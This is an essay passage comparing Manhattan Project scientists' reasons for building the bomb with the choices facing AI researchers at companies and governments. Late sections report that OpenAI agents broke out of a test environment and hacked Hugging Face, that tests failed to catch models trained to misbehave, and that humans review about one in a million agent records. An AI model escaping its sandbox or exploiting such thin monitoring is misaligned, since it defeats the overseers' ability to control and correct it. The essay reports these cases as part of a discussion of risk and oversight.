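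The sociologist Charles Thorpe (2006), in *Oppenheimer*, attributes much of the difference to the schedule. In September 1944 an Army colonel complained that people at Los Alamos kept lax hours, and from October 2 a siren sounded eight times a day. William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of ordnance, warned Groves that September about "tender souls" who might hope that nobody would ever use the bomb. Oppenheimer assured Groves that most of those in charge saw the work as "a responsible mission", which would fail if it stopped in the laboratory. The metallurgist Ed Hammel recalled that Oppenheimer forbade political activity because it took time from the programme. Hammel's claim is too strong, since Robert Wilson held his meeting despite Oppenheimer's warning, and Oppenheimer attended.

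Victor Weisskopf, who worked at Los Alamos, had secretly hoped that the bomb would prove impossible. He wrote that his misgivings faded "imperceptibly" as he got deeper into the daily work, and that constant discussion of burns, radiation sickness and mass death led to "a growing numbness". The Chicago scientists had finished designing the reactors and were under less pressure than those at Los Alamos. They also resented the way the chemical company DuPont ran plutonium production, and so trusted the project's leaders less. But Chicago had Szilard and Franck, so the two laboratories differed in more than their workload.

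Thorpe argues that because only Rotblat left, the project's social organization must explain the work better than anyone's ideas or reasons. But we would also expect few departures if nearly everyone thought the bomb would shorten the war with Japan. His evidence shows more clearly that the schedule kept people from reconsidering, which is different from changing their minds. If people had only been too busy to think, they should have started again when the work let up, and many did. Within weeks of Hiroshima the scientists at Los Alamos had formed an association, and Wilson gave up secret work altogether.

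The physicists had also given the bomb little moral thought before they came under pressure at any laboratory. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) studies how they reacted to the discovery of fission in 1939. Scientists had speculated about atomic energy for decades. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", and in 1916 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said he hoped nobody would release this energy until people had learned to live in peace. Yet in 1939 most nuclear physicists thought a weapon was too distant to consider carefully and assumed that the next generation would build it. Badash and colleagues neither blame nor absolve them. Szilard and Rotblat, who worried about a bomb that year, were exceptions. Most of the scientists at Los Alamos may therefore have arrived in the habit of giving the bomb little moral thought,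 and the schedule there may have prolonged it.

### Recruits at Livermore in the 1980s

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson looked more directly at how a weapons laboratory affects its staff. He moved to Livermore in 1987 and interviewed the laboratory's scientists about their lives. In his book *Nuclear Rites*, he argues that the laboratory shapes its scientists' beliefs and vocabulary and "also molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements" (passage reprinted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization). He treats getting a security clearance as a rite of passage, according to a review by Yee (1998).

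Gusterson asked each scientist whether they had thought about the ethics of the job. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he says that one after another told him he was lucky to have found them because, unlike their colleagues, they did think about it. He concluded that the laboratory gave them no place to discuss ethics together. A scientist with doubts could easily have believed that nobody else shared them, which would have made them harder to voice.

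Most of the scientists Gusterson describes believed that nuclear weapons kept the peace and that nobody would ever use them. In an interview with Guernica, he recalls one who told him he could never work on conventional weapons because that would be immoral. The scientist's position is consistent with that belief, since armies use conventional weapons in every war. But it depends on deterrence never failing, which a designer at Livermore could not test.

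The people who came to Livermore in the 1980s knew that it designed nuclear weapons, so selection must explain some of their agreement. But they were not all hawks. Gusterson's publisher, the University of California Press, says that many were Christians convinced that their work was moral, and that a number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, told Gusterson that most employees had just needed a well-paid job and had never thought much about its morality. If King was right, many recruits arrived without firm views, which gave the laboratory more room to shape them. But Gusterson met these people after they had joined, so they were recalling their earlier beliefs from inside the laboratory.

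Gusterson had feared for years that he would die in a nuclear war. Three years before he moved to Livermore, he debated a Livermore scientist at a high school and was so impressed that his views began to soften, MIT News reports. He had no job at stake, so the same arguments could evidently move an outsider at least a little. A reviewer in MIT Technology Review complained that Gusterson describes how people come to hold such beliefs but ignores whether the beliefs are right. The criticism is fair, because a scientist can pick up a sound belief from an employer.

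### Military money for physics

Funders, as well as employers, could have influenced physicists. The historian Paul Forman argued in 1987 that military money had redirected American physics as a whole and left physicists with only "the illusion of autonomy". Kaiser (2020), a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed Forman's figures in a lecture. Spending on basic physics research grew 25-fold in the fifteen years from the eve of the Second World War. Defence-related agencies, among which Forman reasonably counted the AEC, supplied 96 percent of the money in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, even though the civilian National Science Foundation had opened in between.

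Daniel Kevles, another historian, replied in 1990 with *Cold war and hot physics*. He agrees that defence-related agencies were the main patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but finds that physics flourished and diversified under them, in particle physics as well as in fields with obvious military uses, such as microelectronics. Zuoyue Wang, summarizing the debate in *The politics of big science in the Cold War*, writes that Kevles believes most physicists welcomed this and were content to contribute to national security, especially after the Korean War began.

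Forman and Kevles agree about who funded physics but disagree about whether the patrons or the physicists got their way. Funding shares cannot settle that, because they do not show what physicists would have studied with other money. Wang's example supports Kevles's view that physicists chose what to study. In 1957 Stanford University asked the government for $78 million to build a two-mile accelerator and offered little justification beyond its value to particle physics. The Stanford physicists privately preferred to take the money from the Navy, which left universities more freedom than the AEC did. But the AEC justified its accelerators to Congress as part of the contest with the Soviet Union, so the physicists' freedom depended on that contest continuing, which is closer to Forman's view.

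Later research has also weakened the idea that patrons decided what scientists would find. Heyck and Kaiser (2010) cite a military-funded study of Soviet refugees. The study concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe.

Neither Forman's figures nor Kevles's reply shows that a grant changed anyone's opinion of the hydrogen bomb. The money did make physicists, including some who would not work on weapons, dependent on the weapons establishment. Wilson, for example, made his career in accelerators, and the AEC paid for most of the large ones. Henry Smyth, who had cast the AEC's only vote for Oppenheimer, wrote in *The new responsibilities of physicists* (1955) that physics had "belonged to the physicists" until the war and probably never would again.

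### Minds that events could have changed

If events persuaded the scientists, their views should have shifted soon after the events, and people with no post to protect should have shifted too. John Wheeler, a Princeton professor who returned to weapons work only after the Soviet test of 1949, meets both conditions. Bethe's case is stronger evidence of persuasion, because four months before the Korean War he had written that a war might change his mind. The Korean War explains his return better than his decision to stay, since by 1952 he was also working on a design he thought the Russians could find.

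The Korean War is a less useful test for the profession as a whole, because it alarmed physicists but also, according to Kevles, permanently raised military research spending. A physicist who became friendlier to weapons work in 1951 may have been responding to the war or to the money, and he may not have known which.

The scientists' response to Germany's defeat is harder to explain. The defeat removed the reason many had given for building the bomb, but the pace at Los Alamos increased. The war with Japan gave them a new reason, and anyone who wanted to save lives was right to hurry. But Oppenheimer later explained the rush by saying, "We wanted to have it done before the war was over." That would also describe people who did not want their years of work to be wasted. Bernard Feld, a young physicist there, remembered "tunnel vision" and said that nobody stopped to think. If he was right,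 the scientists did not weigh Germany's surrender against the war with Japan.

Some scientists' convictions did not depend on a particular event. In his memoir, which Byers quotes, Arthur Compton recalls asking Groves whether he would put the United States above mankind. Groves answered that mankind came first, but asked Compton to show him an agency that could serve it better than the United States. Compton admired this answer, and his support for using the bomb followed from it.

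### Who left and who arrived

Los Alamos lost so many people after the war that the average opinion there could have changed even if no individual changed their mind. On September 24, 1946, the physicist John Manley warned Groves that the rapid loss of scientists was endangering national security, according to Y-12 National Security Complex's *Production work up for grabs*. Los Alamos Science (1983) puts the laboratory's staff at 1,200 in 1946 and 3,000 in 1954. Most of the 1954 staff must therefore have joined after Hiroshima, when everyone knew what the laboratory made.

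Few of the recorded reasons for leaving Los Alamos concerned conscience. Y-12 National Security Complex's *Nuclear testing continues* reports that many of the soldiers the Army had drafted out of college wanted to finish their degrees, and many scientists were on loan from teaching posts. In February 1946 the town's water pipes froze for weeks, and residents collected water in buckets from tank trucks. In May the director, Norris Bradbury, gave undecided staff a deadline by announcing that the laboratory would stop paying departing staff's fares home in September, according to *Los Alamos*, a history on the Atomic Archive website.

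Selection explains who stayed on the permanent staff better than it explains the famous advisers. Los Alamos Science notes that the laboratory brought back many senior wartime scientists as consultants, often for months at a time. Bethe and Fermi had both left for universities, but both came back to work on a weapon they had called immoral, and selection cannot explain that change in what they were willing to do.

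It also affected physics more widely. Kaiser shows that after the war the number of new American physics doctorates grew twice as fast as the number in all other fields combined. Within a decade, a large share of the country's physicists had never known their field without military funding.

### Disagreement without a way to act

If scientists disagreed but could do nothing about it, their dissent should have appeared whenever they had a way to express it. It did in the Chicago poll of July 1945, in the lobbying of Congress that autumn, and in 1957, when Rabi could finally speak to a president who would listen.

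Officials and senior scientists closed off some of these opportunities. Thorpe thinks the government created the Scientific Panel less to hear the scientists than to head off opposition like that in Chicago. He also reports that when the Chicago physicist Ralph Lapp brought Szilard's petition to Los Alamos, it reached Oppenheimer at once, who forbade anyone to circulate it. If so, Oppenheimer blocked the petition himself, in addition to talking Teller out of helping with it.

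But scientists who could not change policy could still leave, as Rotblat did, or refuse to come, as Bethe did at first. Wilson recalled that nobody at his 1945 meeting suggested leaving. He and his colleagues trusted Oppenheimer to "do the right thing", and thought he was the only one of their contacts with Washington who would represent them. The members of the General Advisory Committee stayed in 1950 after Lilienthal urged them not to resign. In both cases, people probably stayed more because they believed they had some influence than because they knew they had none.

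### Gaps in the evidence

Much of the testimony about motives comes from people speaking decades later, and memories of the bomb changed with retelling. Thorpe traces how the account of Oppenheimer's reaction to the first test changed. In September 1945 the journalist William Laurence quoted him as calling the test "terrifying" and "not entirely undepressing". The line from the *Bhagavad Gita*, "I am become death", was not attributed to him in print until 1948. In a 1959 book, Laurence claimed to have heard it from Oppenheimer on the day of the test. Oppenheimer's brother Frank, who was there, thought they had both just said, "It worked."

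Feynman, Feld, Weisskopf and Wilson gave their accounts of not thinking, or of growing numb, long after the arms race had made the bomb's consequences clear. By then, they may have found it easier to say they had not thought about the work than to say they had thought about it and approved. Documents from the time, such as Teller's letter to Szilard or Oppenheimer's assurances to Groves, are more reliable evidence, though their writers were also trying to persuade someone.

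Most of the papers and interviews come from eminent men. They could easily find other posts, and officials sometimes listened to them. A junior chemist or a machinist had neither advantage, so the explanations that fit Bethe and Oppenheimer may not fit most of the people who worked under them.

The largest gap in the evidence is that historians do not know how many of the scientists who went quietly back to universities in 1945 and 1946 objected to making more bombs. An objector with a teaching post waiting for him did not need to give any other reason for leaving. If many did object, Rotblat was less unusual than he seems, and selection did more than persuasion or pressure to produce agreement at Los Alamos.

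## What the history can teach AI researchers who join companies or governments

Many people at the leading AI companies think superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might destroy civilization, but they are trying to build it. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) looked for an explanation in Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and found reasons that AI developers also give. Some physicists thought nobody could stop a discovery that nature allowed, and others thought the enemy would build the bomb first. Governments wanted the weapon as a mark of national power. Even people who understood the danger did not quite believe in it. Tallarita, a legal scholar, includes himself in that last group because he has worried about superintelligence since 2015 but admits he has gone on living much as before.

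He concludes that if superintelligence is possible, someone will very probably build it. The history supports a weaker claim, that even if the bomb was bound to come eventually, people had a good deal of influence over when it came and who had it first. Ord points out that all five major powers attempted a bomb during the war, but only the American-led project finished one. He thinks single individuals may have moved the date by a year or more, and that the Americans would probably not have finished in time without British help.

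Posner (2026) writes in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* that the bomb's makers had deep concerns "almost from the outset" but felt impotent, and that AI researchers are now raising similar alarms. The early concern fits Szilard better than most of his colleagues, who gave the bomb little moral thought before Hiroshima. The scientists also had some power, and helped defeat a bill in Congress in the autumn after Hiroshima. Ord credits them with great foresight and some notable successes, but does not think they obviously did good overall.

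Officials invoke the same history for the opposite purpose. In 2024, a commission advising Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

### Objections to the comparison

Gibbons thinks nuclear comparisons are misdirecting American policy. A president can launch nuclear weapons on his own authority and kill huge numbers of people within half an hour. The head of an AI company also makes decisions that could harm millions, but much of that harm would come later, when other people misuse a model the company has released. She still finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility.

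The historian Adam Tooze finds the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project too comforting. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he observes that people speak of the Manhattan Project more readily than of Hiroshima, and that they already know the arms race was survivable. He also thinks the comparison hides who is in charge. A Chinese version of his column, Caixin's *No, the AI Race Is Not Today's "Manhattan Project"* (2026), traces the AI threat to the private sector and the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

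Tooze is right about the money, but he is too kind to the physicists when he contrasts today's financiers with "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls". Most of the scientists at Los Alamos questioned the morality of their work very little until the bomb had gone off.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such work object that AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies lead the field, and people disagree about the risks. Hatz answers that a comparison can help even where the technologies differ, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

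Hatz is right about policy, but most of the works she reviewed concern treaties, agencies and strategy. Someone deciding whether to take a job needs a narrower comparison. The physicists were experts who joined a dangerous project to prevent something worse, inside an organization with its own aims, and many AI researchers are in that position. This is still only one case, as two of the scholars she cites warn, so its lessons are suggestions to test against present facts.

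### How an AI researcher's position differs

AI researchers can leave more easily than Manhattan Project scientists could. Rotblat needed the approval of an Army intelligence chief, who ordered him to hide his reasons, while an AI researcher can resign and join a competitor or a university. AI researchers can also speak out more easily, though employers have tried to prevent it. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May 2024 after journalists reported it.

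An AI researcher may have most of his or her savings in the employer's shares, whose price depends on the company releasing better models. That is a reason to stay that physicists at Los Alamos didn't have, since they drew salaries and had no financial stake in the bomb.

Rival companies make it harder to know what a resignation achieves. No other laboratory could have finished the bomb in the summer of 1945 if Los Alamos had stopped work that year, but if one AI company stops, its customers and much of its staff can move to a competitor.

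AI companies also release models repeatedly, which gives their researchers many chances to object, whereas the scientists in 1945 had a few weeks to influence one decision. But each release may look like a small step from the one before, so it is hard to know which to oppose. Some releases are also irreversible. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that fission requires rare materials and large plants, while a model spreads easily once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public.

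An AI system might also do harm that nobody chose, whereas an atomic bomb destroyed a city because officials chose to drop it. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, worked together to break out of a test environment and hack the website Hugging Face. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies cannot guarantee that their agents are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. Standard tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to misbehave.

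The Manhattan Project faced a danger of this kind in 1942, when Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the world. Ord recounts that Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, who thought accepting Nazi slavery would be better than running such a risk. Further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that it could not happen. They were right, but because of secrecy nobody outside the project reviewed their work, and the people who did review it wanted the bomb.

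Ord compares this with the Bikini test of 1954, for which scientists at Los Alamos wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing to the explosion. The bomb was three times as powerful as they had predicted. He suggests that in 1942 a separate team could have analysed the atmosphere problem independently, while another group looked for the best arguments against going ahead. An AI company could adopt both measures.

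### Is the rival really close?

The physicists learned late that Germany had no serious bomb project. In the meantime, according to Ord, some of the foremost physicists were so worried about German radioactive poisons that by mid-1943 they had begun studying which ones would be best to make themselves. He also thinks signs of the American project slightly accelerated the German one.

Americans later made the same kind of mistake about missiles. In the late 1950s intelligence officials predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 new intelligence showed that the Soviets had perhaps four, while the Americans had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, later regretted spending those years on an illusory threat.

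AI researchers have better evidence about whether they are in a race than either group had, because companies sell their models and outsiders can compare them. But they may find that the race is real. The advocates of the hydrogen bomb were partly right about the Soviet Union, whose physicists had begun work before Truman's decision.

A real race does not automatically justify joining it. One common reason for working at a leading company is that the leader will be able to slow down when danger is near. Hatz reports that Ord rejects plans that put off safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. Soviet spies kept Stalin's physicists informed of the American work, and Ord expects ideas to leak from AI projects at a similar rate even with security as strict as at Los Alamos. The leader would then have very little time for caution. Someone who joins for this reason should ask how many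 months ahead the company is and whether its managers have committed to using that lead to slow down.

### When the reason for joining lapses

Unlike most of his colleagues, Rotblat had decided in advance what would end his reason for working on the bomb.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after three years of training new models there and at OpenAI. Philbrick (2026), in a newsletter for Slate, reports that Coxon had moved from OpenAI earlier that year because Anthropic had a reputation for caring more about safety, but was disappointed. In a public post, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Noah Smith, 2026) reproduces a copy of the post that shows 170 million views. By contrast, Rotblat told his story publicly forty years after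 he left the Manhattan Project.

Evan Hubinger, a colleague at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. But he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". The two men differed less about the risk than about the company, so a researcher deciding whether to stay has to judge both how large the risk is and whether the employer makes it smaller than it would otherwise be.

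That judgment is easier to make honestly if the researcher has written down beforehand what would count against the employer, such as releasing a model that failed the company's own tests or weakening a safety promise because a rival had done so. "To make AI safer" is too vague to serve as a condition, because there will always be more safety work to do.

However, AI researchers have no signal to leave as clear as Germany's surrender, and a new reason for staying can be a good one. Bethe could have stopped working on the hydrogen bomb in 1951, when the Teller-Ulam design ended his hope of proving such a bomb impossible, but what he learned by staying helped him make the case for a test ban in 1958. When a researcher's written condition for leaving is met, they should stop and reconsider, but they may still decide to stay.

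### Organizing before the decision

Groves gave way on military uniforms while he was still recruiting scientists, but the Chicago scientists' report and petition came after the Interim Committee had made its decision.

An earlier attempt was well timed but failed because one team did not go along with it. In March 1939 Szilard, Teller and Fermi met to decide whether to publish papers on the possibility of a chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish but, according to Ord, accepted the majority's decision to keep quiet because "after all this was a democracy". Szilard had also asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris not to publish, but it did so that spring, making the news public.

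In 2018, Google staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) records that Google announced that June it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. The company then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. Staff at Google and Amazon have had less success against a contract the companies signed with Israel in 2021. Hundreds have signed letters or demonstrated because they believe the technology aids a military occupation. The companies maintain that the contract is not for military work, and the dispute was still unresolved in 2024.

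Google's managers still had to decide whether to renew the Maven contract, but in the Israeli case they had already made their decision. Two disputes are too few to prove that timing caused the outcomes, but timing mattered in the same way in 1945.

The victory over Maven did not last. The Pentagon found other suppliers, and Google dropped its ban on weapons work in February 2025. An agreement among staff at one company does not bind anyone else, which is the same problem the physicists in New York had with Paris. Staff at several companies have a better chance if they make a demand together, at least when the customer could otherwise take the contract to a competitor.

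### Channels that an employer cannot close

Groves could stop Szilard's petition but not the scientists' letters to Congress, which did not pass through their employer. AI researchers have been trying to secure similar channels. In 2024 current and former staff of the leading companies signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains why ordinary whistleblower protections may not be enough. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a serious risk without breaking any law, so a rule that protects only people who report crimes would not protect an employee who reported it. Later that year, California passed a law that protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

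Outside inspectors can also carry information out of a company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The next month OpenAI announced agreements with four groups whose assessors will work inside the company and publish independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

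Much depends on how the companies use these powers. The Army censors who cleared the Franck Report in 1946 were supposed to protect secrets, but they also cut a warning about using the bomb on Japan. Both companies granted the access themselves and could presumably end it, whereas Groves could not have dismissed Congress.

A researcher who goes public may reveal something dangerous, will probably lose the trust of former colleagues, and gives up any influence inside the company. The effect may also be brief. Within days of Coxon's resignation, according to Thompson, dozens of politicians around the world were calling for new safety rules. The scientists of 1945 also had strong public support, but much of it disappeared within weeks when news of the Canadian spy arrests broke.

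### Keeping an independent post

Rotblat had a laboratory in Liverpool to go back to. Bethe advised the government from a university, so he could have lost his clearance and still earned a living. A researcher whose income, reputation and friends all come from one company has much more to lose by disagreeing with it.

Researchers who stay outside miss knowledge that insiders have. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found a divide between interviewees at companies and those at universities. Every participant at a leading company had thought seriously about AI that improves itself and regularly discussed it at work. They had also watched outsiders' objections fail one after another as the models improved. One participant thought academics were "less clued in" than many members of the public.

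Part of this divide arises because "deep believers" often leave universities for the companies. More sceptical participants added that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. But if the staff are even partly right, independent critics may be judging outdated models, much as Oppenheimer lacked current classified information after he lost his clearance.

An outside post may also be less independent than it looks. University physicists in the early Cold War depended on military money, and outside AI researchers similarly often need the companies' models and computers. But depending on a company for access does not necessarily stop researchers from criticizing it. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, one of the four groups with an OpenAI agreement, and their report is very critical of OpenAI and Anthropic.

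Company staff can keep some independence without leaving. They can publish under their own names, stay in touch with colleagues elsewhere, and avoid spending that depends on the company's shares rising.

### Bargaining power when models do the research

Staff can put pressure on an employer only while it needs them. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's view that AI workers' protests have benefited from a shared culture and a shortage of people with their skills. That shortage may soon ease.

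Pistillo and colleagues collected figures the companies have published about themselves. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude also writes more than 90 percent of the code the company adds to its software. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. At OpenAI's research organization, agents did 5.7 days of work for every day of human work.

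These figures do not mean that Anthropic could dismiss a quarter of its researchers, because leading a piece of work is different from doing it unsupervised, and people still set the general direction and decide whether to release a model. For a time, automation may even give the remaining staff more power, because someone who refuses to approve the next step holds up much more work than before. A research process can go only as fast as its slowest step, and Anthropic reports that about 80 percent of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for a human.

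That delay also gives the company a strong reason to automate the step. Pistillo and colleagues report that the leading companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028. Until then, a few senior people, such as chief executives and chief scientists, make the most important decisions. Junior staff are likely to lose their bargaining power first, and they have often been the ones to protest. Many of the scientists who signed Szilard's petition or lobbied Congress were young.

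Automation also reduces the number of people who see the work. Monitoring software at Anthropic flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that humans review no more than about one in a million of all records of agents' work. Researchers in an automated laboratory could be as ignorant as the workers Groves kept uninformed by rule, and so unable to object, because nobody has time to look.

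If the companies' forecasts are right, AI researchers are in a period, perhaps a short one, like 1951 and 1952, when scientists could have delayed the hydrogen bomb by refusing to work on it.

### The case for joining a company

Meitner and Rasetti refused to work on the bomb, and Los Alamos built it without them. If everyone who fears superintelligence stays away from the companies building it, those companies will hire people who do not fear it and are less likely to notice a problem or delay a release because of one.

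A careful AI researcher can also work on making the technology itself safer. This had almost no equivalent at Los Alamos, because nobody could make an atomic bomb harmless to the city beneath it. If researchers learn to make AI systems do what people intend, they will have removed much of the danger and kept a technology with many peaceful uses.

Some of this work is possible only from inside. In 1942, only people in the project could check whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Pistillo and colleagues expect AI companies to use their most capable systems internally before anyone else sees them, and think these systems carry the highest risk of escaping human control. Having worked inside can also make a later warning more credible. Philbrick introduced Coxon as "someone worth listening to" because he had just left Anthropic.

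This is a strong case for jobs that consist of finding and fixing dangers. It is much weaker for jobs that make models more capable, as Coxon's did, because a company that builds faster pushes its rivals to hurry. Even safety work can have this effect. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can raise the total risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

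A recruit can ask whether the job includes the power to delay anything. An evaluator whose findings can stop a release has that power, unlike an engineer who repairs faults so that the release can go ahead on time.

### Government posts

A researcher who joins a government can help it make rules for every AI company, instead of making a single company more careful. Pistillo and colleagues write that American policymakers are "flying blind" because companies choose whether to disclose how much of their research they have automated, and each uses its own measures. They want a federal centre to set a common standard. Officials will struggle to write one, or to tell whether a company has met it, without colleagues who have trained large models. Bethe's 1958 panel on nuclear testing shows how useful such people can be when the laboratories' own experts have to agree on the facts with everyone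 else.

But governments also want to win races. A "Manhattan Project 2" would need AI researchers too, and need them to work quickly. The civilian agency that the scientists successfully campaigned for in 1946 mainly made atomic weapons. Before accepting a post, a researcher should find out whether the office they would join has the power to restrain anyone.

Government employees have no shares in the technology, but secrecy may restrict them more than it restricts company employees. Coxon could publicly announce his reasons on the day he resigned. An adviser who learns something alarming from classified documents may never be free to repeat it, and officials can take away a clearance, as they did with Oppenheimer. Truman's advisers on the hydrogen bomb could not tell the public that they had opposed a crash programme.

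An adviser's influence also depends on who is in office. Rabi's committee waited six years for a president who would use it. An AI researcher who joins a government in late 2026 may not have that long, because the companies forecast that machines will be running their research by 2028.
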